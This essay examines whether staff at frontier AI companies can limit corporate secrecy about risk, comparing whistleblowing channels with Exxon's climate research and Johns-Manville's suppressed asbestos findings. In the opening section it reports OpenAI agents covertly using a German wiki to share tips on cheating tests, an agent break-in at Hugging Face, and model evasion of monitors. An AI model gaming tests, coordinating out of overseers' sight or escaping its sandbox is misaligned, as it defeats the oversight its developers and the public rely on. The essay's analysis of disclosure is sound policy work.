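# Whether staff can limit secrecy about risk at AI companies: motives, job moves and professional networks

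## What an AI company could keep secret, and how its staff could reveal it

AI companies, also called frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour before the public can use them, so they are often the first to see that something is wrong. What everyone else learns depends on what the company publishes and what its staff will reveal without permission.

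Scientists and doctors at two companies in older industries knew of serious risks but did little to tell the general public, which gives some reason for worry about AI companies. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming from the late 1970s, and the company later spent years publicly casting doubt on climate science. Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, had medical evidence from the 1930s that asbestos dust damaged workers' lungs, and kept much of that evidence from the workers.

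Staff at AI companies might act differently. Many are safety-motivated, meaning they took the job partly because they think advanced AI could cause great harm and want to reduce that risk. Staff also move often between rival companies and belong to a small professional community whose members talk to one another a lot. Other factors make them less likely to reveal secrets. Company shares make up much of their pay, contracts restrict what they may say, and managers can hire people unlikely to make trouble. Managers can also limit each piece of information to the people who need it for their work (compartmentalisation).

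### General warnings and risk findings

A general warning is a public statement that AI, or the race to build it, is dangerous, but it reveals no specific evidence. A risk finding is specific evidence that a company holds about danger, such as a test result, an incident report or an internal study.

Senior people at AI companies now give general warnings openly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected several from about a week in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

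These public warnings, which nobody had to leak, are limited evidence. They show how worried some well-informed people are, but outsiders can check very little in them and regulators can hardly act on them. They also don't commit a company to disclosing specifics. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, which are one way for outsiders to get risk findings. Hearing so many warnings, listeners may even wrongly assume that people who talk freely about extinction have already disclosed all the specifics.

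An incident in 2026 showed that a company could still withhold a finding. For about two months, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used a nearly dormant German wiki as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests OpenAI was running on them. The public learned of it on 4 September from a Reuters story, which CP24 carried as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It did not say when it had learned of the incident, and it argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. Two members of Congress had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases like its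 agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. One of them said the company had refused to answer.

The abilities of unreleased models are harder still for outsiders to see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that companies use for their own research and engineering. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries of companies' risk assessments of internal use, and the European Union's code of practice requires some description of that use. Neither specifies what companies must make public. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose, among other things, any sudden jump in an internal model's abilities in fields such as hacking, and whether staff have tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. If a test found that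 a model could do so, that finding would be of the most serious kind, and outsiders would have no way of knowing it existed.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them, and that rivals could profit from details of research methods. They suggest redacted summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators or trusted auditors. So a finding that isn't made public has not necessarily been suppressed. Secrecy is worrying when a finding reaches nobody outside the company who could act on it.

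### From knowing to telling

Disclosure means any act that brings a risk finding to outsiders. To disclose a finding, a staff member must know about it, see that it matters, be willing to tell, and be able to tell without facing consequences they can't bear. The finding must then reach an audience that believes it.

The sequence draws heavily on research on whistleblowers, current or former insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, describes two decisions an insider makes: whether the activity is wrong, and whether to report it. Near and Miceli expected people to judge an activity wrong more readily when it conflicts with their own values and when the evidence is unambiguous. They argued that whether people report it depends on how serious the activity seems, whether they know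 where to report it, whether they expect reporting to work, and personal circumstances such as other job prospects and emotional support.

A hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) shows how easily the sequence can fail. A routine safety test reveals that a new model will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks once a user has talked it past its safeguards. Under pressure to match its rivals' releases, the company adds protections that employees think anyone could get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. We can extend the case by supposing that six people ran the test.

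If six employees see a model's raw test results and the rest are told only that it passed, the rest have nothing to reveal, however brave or worried they are.

The six may also not recognize how important the result is. They read alarming results every week, and may take this one for a fault that another team will fix. Something similar happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Staff saw warning signs weeks beforehand and decided that the test did not need to stop, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

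Even if one of the six does grasp the danger, that evaluator may keep quiet out of loyalty, or in the belief that a scandal would only help a less careful competitor, or because a cautious person seems more useful inside the company than outside it. An evaluator who gets past those doubts must then weigh the personal risks, which could include losing a job and a large sum in shares, and being sued. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that workers on employer-sponsored visas can also lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed.

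If an evaluator talks to a reporter but brings no documents, the company can reply that the model passed its tests. The reporter cannot rerun the tests, so either the story goes unpublished or readers take it as a grudge.

A break at any of these points leaves the public uninformed, and outsiders can't tell where it happened. A break at the last point can also prevent the earlier steps, because people who expect to be ignored may never start. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80% ranked the prospect of a report having some effect among their two most important motives for reporting, while about 40% named protection from retaliation.

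Someone who knows of a finding but cannot risk speaking out may tell a colleague who can. The company therefore keeps the secret only if nobody who hears it makes it public.

### Shares and contracts

Much of what staff risk by speaking out comes from a few standard terms of employment. An employee's promised shares vest, meaning they become the employee's own, after a set period of work. An employee dismissed halfway through that period normally loses any unvested shares.

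A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing a company's confidential information, which will usually include findings about risk. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts, so it can also cover general warnings. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign very broad versions of both or lose their vested shares. As Bullock and Arnold recount, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

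A non-compete agreement bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. It does not restrict speech, but it gives employees more reason to fear being dismissed for speaking out, because they could not move straight to a competitor.

### The channels

An internal complaint can include everything, even documents, because the information never leaves the company. For the same reason it is not yet disclosure, but it is where most people begin. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, followed 868 cases from a British advice line and found that people generally made two or even three attempts inside the organisation before they went outside it, if they ever did. With each attempt, they tended to seek someone more independent. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found a similar pattern.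 Half of their whistleblowers first went to someone inside, but at least 83% ended with someone outside. They drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, which leaves out people who complained once and then gave up.

This first channel looks weak at AI companies. Most insiders do not know whether their employer has an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with the founder of a group that supports such staff. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that complaints go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

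A published paper gives outsiders the most information, including methods, numbers and sometimes enough detail for others to repeat the work. It normally needs the employer's consent, so it works best for findings that the company is willing to make public. Official incident reports have the same limitation. Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI released a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was also starting a new process for reporting safety issues internally. These steps made OpenAI more open, though they followed a leak.

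Staff can report confidential details to an authority with the power to investigate. Their legal protection is incomplete, because whistleblower law in many places covers only breaches of existing law, and a dangerous test result may not involve one. The officials who receive the report also have to understand it, so Ganz and Koch want the receiving agencies to have access to AI experts. Even then, the authority may not tell the public what it learns. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident but, Nolan writes, would not say when the report arrived, so the public cannot tell whether officials knew before the newspapers did.

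A leak is disclosure without the company's permission, usually to a journalist and often anonymous. It can reveal anything the source has seen or copied. Anonymity makes speaking less risky but also makes the source harder to believe, so a leak is more convincing when other evidence confirms it. The wiki story relied on two people familiar with the matter and on research that outsiders published the same day.

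Resignation statements and joint letters show who is concerned, but both tend to give general warnings. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", but cited no test, incident or study in the passages Axios quotes. People who leave remain bound by any non-disclosure agreement, so a broad judgement is the safest thing for them to publish. Joint letters spread the risk over many people, but everyone has to agree on the text. In the best-known letter, from 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" about serious risks more than they gave such warnings.

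### Where each force acts

The forces on either side bear on different steps, and few of them meet head-on.

| Step | What could help disclosure | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the finding | Job moves and professional contacts, which spread information | Compartmentalisation |
| Seeing that it matters | Safety motives; friends elsewhere to compare notes with | Selective hiring |
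| Being willing to tell | Safety motives | Selective hiring; a stake in the share price |
| Bearing the cost | A ready job at a rival; support from peers | Unvested shares; restrictive contracts |
| Being believed | Contacts who can confirm the account or vouch for its source | Compartmentalisation, which leaves few people with documents |

An employee must both know about a finding and see a reason to speak before they will reveal it, so neither safety motives nor a job offer from a rival is enough on its own. Even when an engineer takes a finding to a new company, colleagues there may have their own reasons to keep it quiet, which further limits job moves as a check on secrecy.

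The small community's effect on secrecy is the hardest to judge. Its members could pass on findings, support people who speak out and help outsiders judge whom to trust. But Beri and Baker suggest that the social consequences of whistleblowing may be severe in such a tight-knit industry, and social pressure was a deterrent in between 47% and 77% of their cases. The friends who might stand by a whistleblower are often colleagues who also hold shares in the company.

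## Exxon's climate scientists: open publication and public doubt

Exxon's climate scientists could disclose what they knew without leaking it, because the company let them publish, often with university partners. Most of their papers treated warming caused by fossil fuels as real. But from the late 1980s Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999, cast doubt on the same science in speeches and newspaper advertisements. The researchers who knew better left it to others to object.

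### The research programme

In July 1977, Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, 2023). He warned that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

A year later Exxon hired Edward Garvey, a new graduate in chemical engineering, to help a senior scientist set up a research project on how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb. Garvey (2019), in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, describes how the team fitted a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, with instruments that measured the gas in the air and the surface water along its route between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. At its peak the project cost Exxon more than $900,000 a year. Two geochemists at Columbia University joined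 as partners and insisted on sharing the findings freely.

Exxon had its own reasons to accept those terms. Garvey's superiors said that the company wanted a "place at the table" when scientists and policymakers discussed climate change, and that working with respected academics would help it get one. Managers also wanted to know what to expect. In Frontline's television documentary *The Power of Big Oil* (2022), Garvey reads from a 1979 presentation that proposed a team able to "credibly carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

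Around 1980 Exxon also began hiring climate modellers from universities. Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, became a paid consultant to the modelling group in 1981. Hoffert (2019) recalls in *Written Testimony* that he made publication in peer-reviewed journals a condition of taking part, and says Exxon welcomed it.

Exxon's managers did receive warnings about climate change. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes a 1979 internal study, which reported that under the most widely held theory, present trends in fossil fuel use would bring "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". A 1982 briefing, marked as proprietary, circulated widely among managers. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1°C, and said that melting Antarctic ice could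 raise the sea by some five metres and flood much of the American East Coast. But it also said that nobody had unambiguous evidence of warming so far, and that big changes in energy use would be premature.

In the same year Roger Cohen, who managed the modelling group, wrote to a superior that the group's results agreed with those of most researchers in the field. He argued that Exxon had an ethical responsibility to permit publication and that "to do otherwise would be a breach of Exxon's public position".

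Then the oil price fell, and Exxon laid off staff and shut the tanker project so abruptly that the team never finished processing its data. The team had published one paper, about the equipment. Garvey and Richard Werthamer, a former manager, both link the closure to the fall in the oil market, and neither suggests that Exxon wanted to bury the results. The Columbia scientists later used the tanker data in several of their own papers.

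The modelling work survived. Hoffert's group published eight peer-reviewed papers, three during the consultancy and five after it ended in 1987. Haroon Kheshgi, who joined Exxon in 1986, became the company's main academic author on climate.

For several years the company's leaders did not contradict any of this. In a 1984 speech recorded in Inside Climate News' *Clifton Garvin*, Exxon's chief executive said that the greenhouse effect would presumably raise global temperatures. This changed after June 1988, when James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told Congress that human-caused warming had begun, and politicians started discussing limits on fossil fuels. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that an Exxon memo had called Hansen's testimony a "critical event". Another internal memo that year set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

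Lee Raymond, who led Exxon from 1993 to 2005, called the evidence of human influence on the climate "inconclusive" in a 1996 speech. In a 2005 television interview, Raymond, whose doctorate was in chemical engineering, attributed warming to sunspots and the Earth's wobble and told viewers, according to USC Dornsife, "Look, I am a scientist."

### Comparing the papers with the advertisements

To measure the gap between the two messages, Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents on climate change: internal papers, peer-reviewed articles, other publications such as conference papers and pamphlets, and "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of newspaper editorials. All the advertorials came from *The New York Times*.

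One of the two researchers read every document and recorded whether its authors accepted that warming was real and human-caused, doubted it, did both or took no position. As a check, both researchers separately coded 36 of the documents, and they agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases. To allow for the state of knowledge at the time, they treated doubt about whether the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reached each conclusion in those years.

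| Type of document | Number | Number with a position | Share of those accepting human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil told readers that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". The IPCC had found a discernible human influence on the climate two years earlier.

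The figure for internal documents depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% of the documents that took a position accepted human-caused warming outright, while 61% combined acceptance with doubt. Nearly all of these documents date from before 1990, when a careful scientist would have written that way. Exxon's staff had told managers that serious warming was likely but not certain and that much about it was unclear, and the advertisements conveyed mainly the uncertainty. For the advertorials, the allowance could only help the company, since it excused early doubts.

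In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the science behind the warnings by comparing Exxon's forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They found 16 projections, dated between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists had produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside research that the scientists had passed on.

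Between 63% and 83% of the projections were statistically consistent with later observations, depending on the method of comparison. They forecast average warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a "skill score", on which 100% means a perfect match and zero means no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. Exxon's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. In reports from 1979 to 1985, the company's scientists had also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. Yet in 1999 Raymond said climate projections were based on unproven models or "sheer speculation".

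Given these results, nobody who had read Exxon's own research could honestly dismiss climate models as worthless. But the results also support the company's statement to Frontline that it never had "any unique or superior knowledge about climate science", since its scientists knew roughly as much as other scientists.

### The company's defence and the dispute over method

ExxonMobil's main reply to its critics is that it hid nothing. It points to a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, published since 1983, and says it has discussed climate risks openly throughout. Supran and Oreskes conclude that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it, but they accuse it of misleading people who don't read scientific journals.

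In a comment published in 2020, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials and had not clearly distinguished Exxon from Mobil. Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that most of the advertorials were about subjects other than climate change. They also ran a wider search that found 1,448 advertisements, reported in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 72% expressed doubt. The original figure was 81%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

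Swarup's point about the two companies is stronger. Before the merger, the advertorials in the study were Mobil's, while most of the research was Exxon's. Pooling them makes it look as if one company contradicted itself throughout the 1990s, when for much of that time Mobil was contradicting Exxon's scientists. Supran and Oreskes still have good evidence that each company misled the public. It includes a 1983 status report in which Mobil staff described the possible warming and the prospect of flooded coastal cities, and, for Exxon, Raymond's speeches. After the merger, that defence no longer applies. Between 2000 and 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position expressed doubt, while the company's scientists kept publishing papers that accepted the human cause of warming.

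A second critic, the communications professor Kimberly Neuendorf, criticized the coding. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she argued that the researchers had made up their minds years earlier and that one of them had said so on Twitter in 2015. The Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* quotes her as saying that coders should ideally be "blind to the research questions or goals". Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had paid for her review to help it defend lawsuits, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it.

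That reply addresses Neuendorf's motives better than it addresses her argument. Blind coding would have been a stronger method, and in the addendum the two researchers again coded the positions themselves, after assistants had sorted most of the advertisements for relevance. Still, bias in borderline cases probably could not produce a gap as wide as 83% against 12%, and the researchers published the quotations behind every decision so that others could check them.

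Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Accurately Predicted Global Warming, Years Before Casting Doubt on Climate Science* notes that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported groups backing lawsuits against Exxon, paid for part of Supran's work, and that Oreskes had been a paid consultant to a law firm that filed such lawsuits. ExxonMobil's spokesman cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared the company of misleading investors about climate risk. That case concerned what ExxonMobil had told its shareholders, so the ruling leaves open whether the company misled newspaper readers.

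### Why the papers did not inform the public

Half of the company's peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer. Supran and Oreskes infer from this that the papers had an average readership of tens to hundreds. The papers were highly technical, and most appeared in journals available only to subscribers and academic libraries. The two researchers needed the libraries of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and loans from abroad, to collect the company's academic documents.

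Even people who sought out the papers would have found little warning in them. Only 10 of the 72 dealt with the possible effects of warming, and most were about research methods or ways of cutting emissions. A third took no position on the cause of warming, which is normal in specialist work but does little to help a citizen decide whom to believe.

The publication record also depended heavily on one person. Kheshgi co-authored 52 of the 72 papers, and the electronic file listing ExxonMobil's publications is titled "Haroon's CV". The list is mostly the work of Kheshgi and his academic partners, so its length can make the research look more like a company-wide effort than it was.

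Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought advertising space on the opinion page of *The New York Times* every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, at roughly $31,000 per advertisement in 2016 prices. Most of the advertisements were about subjects other than climate change, but unlike the scientists' papers, each one was in plain English and could reach millions of readers.

Citation counts understate what the scientists achieved. Kheshgi contributed to the IPCC's 1995 report and helped write the summary for policymakers in its 2001 report, so his work, and through it Exxon's, contributed to documents that governments used. Officials and other specialists could learn from it, but a newspaper reader could not easily learn that the company's own researchers disagreed with the advertisement on the page. For readers to find out, someone had to read both the journal and the newspaper, know who employed the scientist,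 and point out the disagreement publicly.

Little of that happened until 2015, when journalists at Inside Climate News and elsewhere published Exxon's internal memos, some from archives the company had given to the University of Texas. The basic science in the memos was well known by then, but people were shocked that Exxon's managers had received the warnings decades earlier.

### Why the scientists did not contradict the company

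Hansen told Frontline that scientists have "a moral obligation to point out the implications of their findings". He worked for the government, which made it easier to act on that belief. Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who also worked outside the company, objected to a graph in ExxonMobil's 2000 advertorial "Unsettled Science". He had produced the data, which covered a patch of the Atlantic, and called the company's use of them "very misleading".

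The accounts from Exxon's own people offer less evidence and came late. Garvey and Hoffert first testified to Congress in October 2019, about thirty years after the public doubt began, at a hearing on the oil industry's "efforts to suppress the truth". Memories change over that long. The scientists who stayed at the company through the 1990s would be better witnesses, because they have more to explain than Garvey and Hoffert.

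Timing is part of the answer, and it is well documented. Werthamer left in 1982 and Garvey in 1983, when the chief executive was still acknowledging the greenhouse effect in public, so they had nothing to contradict. Garvey told Frontline of being "heartbroken" when the research ended, which is a different complaint from having seen the company lie. By the time the advertisements ran, Garvey had no inside knowledge of managers' plans.

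Long careers at Exxon also would not explain why such people kept quiet later. Garvey went on to work for consulting firms, where the main client was the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to Inside Climate News' *Edward Garvey*. Hoffert was a university professor who stopped taking Exxon's money in 1987. Career worries may well have mattered for those who remained. Kheshgi was still publishing as a company scientist decades after joining, and had a good deal to lose from a public quarrel. But that is an inference from the length of Kheshgi's career, not from anything Kheshgi is on record as saying.

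Hoffert, who knew the science, saw the campaign and had an independent job, is the hardest case. In written testimony, Hoffert reported being "greatly distressed" by the campaign and called the company's conduct "immoral", yet kept writing papers with Exxon colleagues until at least 2002.

Hoffert testified that he worked with Exxon's scientists because he thought their names on papers acknowledging climate change might reduce the polarisation around it, and because he hoped the research would persuade the company to invest in cleaner energy. He admitted that this might seem naive, but pointed out that Exxon also employed M. Stanley Whittingham, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on lithium batteries. With that technology and its climate forecasts, Exxon might have built an electric car business decades before Tesla.

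If that was the plan, a public attack on Exxon could have ruined it. Hoffert does not say this, so his motive is a guess, but the hopes are documented. Some AI company staff similarly believe they can do more good inside than outside. In Hoffert's case, the papers were published but the hoped-for investment did not follow.

The open state of the science probably made silence easier too. Other scientists had the same results and Exxon's researchers could publish theirs, so a researcher might have felt that the duty to inform people was already met. Cohen's 1982 memo gives some support to this reading, since the ethical responsibility he described was to publish in the scientific literature. That other researchers also saw their duty as ending there is an inference. This reading explains why nobody leaked a climate model, but not why researchers would let a false advertisement stand.

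Perhaps the researchers saw their role as technical. Garvey remembers the tanker project as "research for the sake of doing research", and Hoffert mostly describes modelling the carbon cycle and teaching Exxon's scientists the latest work. But both also hoped for more. Garvey believed that Exxon wanted to be part of the solution, and Hoffert wanted to change its investments. They may have thought that drawing public conclusions was someone else's job, but they cared about those conclusions.

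Exxon's scientists were not responsible for the advertising. Hoffert blames the "front office", and Exxon drew up its 1980 communications plan with outside public relations advisers, aiming at "opinion leaders who are not scientists". Before the merger, Mobil's advertorials came from a competitor. This division of labour is documented. Researchers may also have decided that the statements had nothing to do with them, but that is conjecture.

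That division was never complete either. A 1978 internal memo said climate research would have "great public relations value", and a year later professional photographers filmed Garvey on the tanker so Exxon could show the project to shareholders. At least some of the scientists knew the company was using their work to improve its image.

A later employee describes a kind of inattention that the older accounts leave out. Lindsey Gulden, a climate scientist who worked at ExxonMobil as a data scientist for more than a decade, told DeSmog's *Q&A* (2024) that she thought hard about the company and climate change only after it fired her in 2020. She says she was fired for reporting an unrelated fraud. Her case cannot tell us much about the 1990s, but it suggests that people trained to understand a problem can work for years at a company involved in it without thinking it is their place to raise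 it.

Real scientific uncertainty partly excuses Exxon's conduct in the early years. In 1982 its own staff did not expect anyone to detect warming before 1995. That excuse no longer held when the advertising was heaviest. Courthouse News reported that Hoffert told Congress the consensus on the threat was "totally clinched" by 1997. Supran and Oreskes count nine advertorials promoting doubt in that year alone.

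Neither man mentioned threats or gagging clauses in his written testimony. Exxon's scientists had unusual freedom to publish, and nobody seems to have punished them for using it. The company could still mislead the public, because it controlled the channel that reached more people and no one inside it publicly compared its statements with the scientists' papers. A company's list of publications is therefore good evidence of what specialists could learn, but weak evidence of how honest the company has been with everyone else. The same caution applies to AI companies that publish safety research, whatever their internal rules on publication.

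Blocking its researchers' papers would also have kept little secret for Exxon, because university and government scientists were reaching the same results with their own models. A company gains far more from deciding what its scientists may publish when it holds evidence nobody else has, as asbestos firms did when they paid for research they could withhold.

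## Johns-Manville's doctors and the Saranac Laboratory: research its sponsors could withhold

Asbestos is a heat-resistant fibrous mineral that builders and shipyards used for insulation for much of the twentieth century. Its dust can scar the lungs (asbestosis) and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. By 1943 Johns-Manville had evidence from mice suggesting that asbestos could cause cancer. The asbestos companies had reserved the right to decide what their researchers could publish, whereas Exxon let its climate scientists publish their work.

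### The terms at Saranac

The Saranac Laboratory, in northern New York, belonged to a foundation that had long worked on tuberculosis. Its director, LeRoy Gardner, was the leading American authority on how dust affects the lungs of animals. In 1936 Johns-Manville's chief attorney, Vandiver Brown, organised a group of asbestos companies to pay for Gardner's experiments. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a law firm's podcast, describes the clause in their contract that gave the companies control over publication. A sponsor's letter from 1948 confirms that at least one company understood the clause to mean that the results belonged to whoever had paid for them.

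Sponsored research of this kind had a legitimate use. In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995), Gerrit Schepers, a South African doctor who first visited Saranac in 1949 and later ran it, describes Gardner's work for another sponsor, a glassmaker. Gardner was supposed to warn the company quickly if a dust did harm, so that it could act. He had some of the animals killed every three months to catch early damage. Very few lived to the ages when cancer was likely to appear, so a laboratory that worked this way could miss cancers without anyone hiding them.

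Gardner published a study of asbestos in 1931. After that, according to Schepers, the findings went to the sponsors in quarterly reports, and Gardner did not have permission to publish them. The ban was not quite total. A draft of *Experimental Studies of Asbestosis* by Vorwald, Durkan and Pratt (1950), who worked at Saranac after Gardner, cites a 1942 article by Gardner on chrysotile, the type of asbestos mined in Quebec.

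### Nine mice out of eleven

In one experiment Gardner had mice breathe chrysotile dust. Schepers printed the handwritten notes on 11 of them, which cover periods of 12 to 24 months. Gardner judged that nine had tumours. In one mouse a cancer had replaced a lobe of the left lung and spread to the liver and spleen. Several other entries describe adenomas, which are benign, and in one case Gardner could not decide whether he was looking at a tumour or the effects of an old abscess.

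Gardner put the rate in these mice, nine out of 11 (81.8%), at six times the usual rate for such mice at Saranac. That implies a usual rate of about 14%, at which nine or more cases in 11 mice would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The comparison is weaker than this calculation suggests, because Gardner had no unexposed mice in the same experiment and had to rely on what the laboratory had seen in other mice.

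Gardner knew this. He reported the tumours to Johns-Manville in 1943 and wanted to repeat the work with a control group and with mice that rarely develop cancer. He asked the National Cancer Institute, a federal research body, for $10,000, and its committee turned him down in January 1944.

Half a century later, the meaning of the notes was still disputed. Philip Enterline, an epidemiologist, argued in 1993 that Gardner had seen only ordinary mouse adenomas, and that his request for more money showed he doubted his own result. Schepers answered that scientists repeat experiments they believe in, and that the notes plainly describe malignant tumours. The notes support Schepers on the mouse whose cancer had spread, and Enterline on several of the others. Nobody can settle the dispute, because the slides have disappeared. Even if Enterline was right, the result was a good reason to run a larger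 experiment soon.

Gardner also received evidence from human cases. Between 1944 and 1946, Ivan Sabourin, chief attorney for the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, confidentially brought him material from 11 asbestos workers with cancer, two of whom had mesothelioma. Gardner was preparing a long monograph on asbestos when he died in the autumn of 1946.

### The sponsors delete a paragraph

The laboratory's temporary director sent Gardner's manuscript to Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had published one of the first reports of lung cancer in a patient with asbestosis. Lynch advised publishing it unchanged, although he was a consultant to one of the sponsors. According to the law firm's podcast, the companies instead agreed at a meeting in January 1947 to delete the references to cancer and tumours.

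A report that the laboratory sent them in September 1948 still had a paragraph headed "Neoplasm", meaning a tumour. Brown circulated the report with his comments, and one reply has survived. In a confidential letter, an executive at Keasbey & Mattison (1948), another asbestos company, told Brown that he fully agreed with him. He wrote that the report was "the property of those who advanced the funds", that it should cover animals only, and that the entire paragraph on tumours should go because the experiments were "inconclusive". He also listed the findings he considered most significant, including that only long fibres seemed to do specific harm. He accepted Brown's invitation to discuss the report over lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom on 11 November. Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making quotes Brown's own record of his instructions: "All references to cancers and tumors deleted."

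It was reasonable to call results from 11 mice without controls "inconclusive", but that was a poor reason to stay silent. The sponsors could have published the results with that caveat, or immediately funded the better experiment Gardner had designed. By late 1948, they had known of the tumours for five years and had done neither.

Arthur Vorwald, who had succeeded Gardner, published the paper with two colleagues in 1951. Schepers found that it repeated Gardner's descriptions of lung damage almost word for word but left out the mice with cancer. Because the paper's stated subject was experimental asbestosis, readers had no reason to suspect the omission.

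In the same year the laboratory began the experiment Gardner had planned. It exposed 179 mice to chrysotile at about the level then considered safe for workers, and kept 181 in clean air. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had tumours, compared with 5.5% of the others. By the end of the study, the exposed mice had 5.7 times the risk of the others. This experiment had a proper control group, so the old objection no longer applied, but the laboratory did not publish these results either.

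### The company doctor

Kenneth Smith was a doctor at Johns-Manville's clinic in Quebec in the late 1940s and the company's medical director from 1952 to 1966. A company doctor examined the workers and read their X-rays, so he was often the first to know that one of them was ill. But he reported to their employer, which would have to pay compensation if they could no longer work.

In a 1949 memorandum, Smith considered workers whose X-rays showed early asbestosis but who still felt well. Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making quotes his advice that such a man "should not be told of his condition". Smith reasoned that the man could then live and work undisturbed, that the news itself might make him ill, and that the company would benefit from his experience. Many doctors at the time kept bad news from patients, and asbestosis had no cure, but a man who knew he had it could have looked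 for a job away from the dust.

The evidence that Johns-Manville's executives kept diagnoses from workers to save money is weaker. Charles Roemer, who had worked for another manufacturer, Unarco, testified about a meeting in the early 1940s at which either Lewis Brown, Johns-Manville's president, or his brother Vandiver mocked Unarco for telling workers that they had asbestosis. Roemer asked whether Johns-Manville would let them work until they dropped dead. According to the law firm Baron & Budd, he testified that Brown answered, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." Roemer was recalling a conversation from decades earlier, and no document from the time confirms it.

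In 1976, lawyers for sick workers questioned Smith under oath in a federal case in Pennsylvania, which a later court decision on Leagle describes. He testified that he had recommended a caution label for asbestos products in the early 1950s. As he understood it, the company made a business decision to refuse, because calling a product hazardous could reduce sales. Johns-Manville began using such labels in 1964. If Smith's account is right, he objected, but only inside the company, and he stayed for more than a decade after it overruled him. He was testifying about his own conduct, so he had an obvious interest in saying he had recommended a label.

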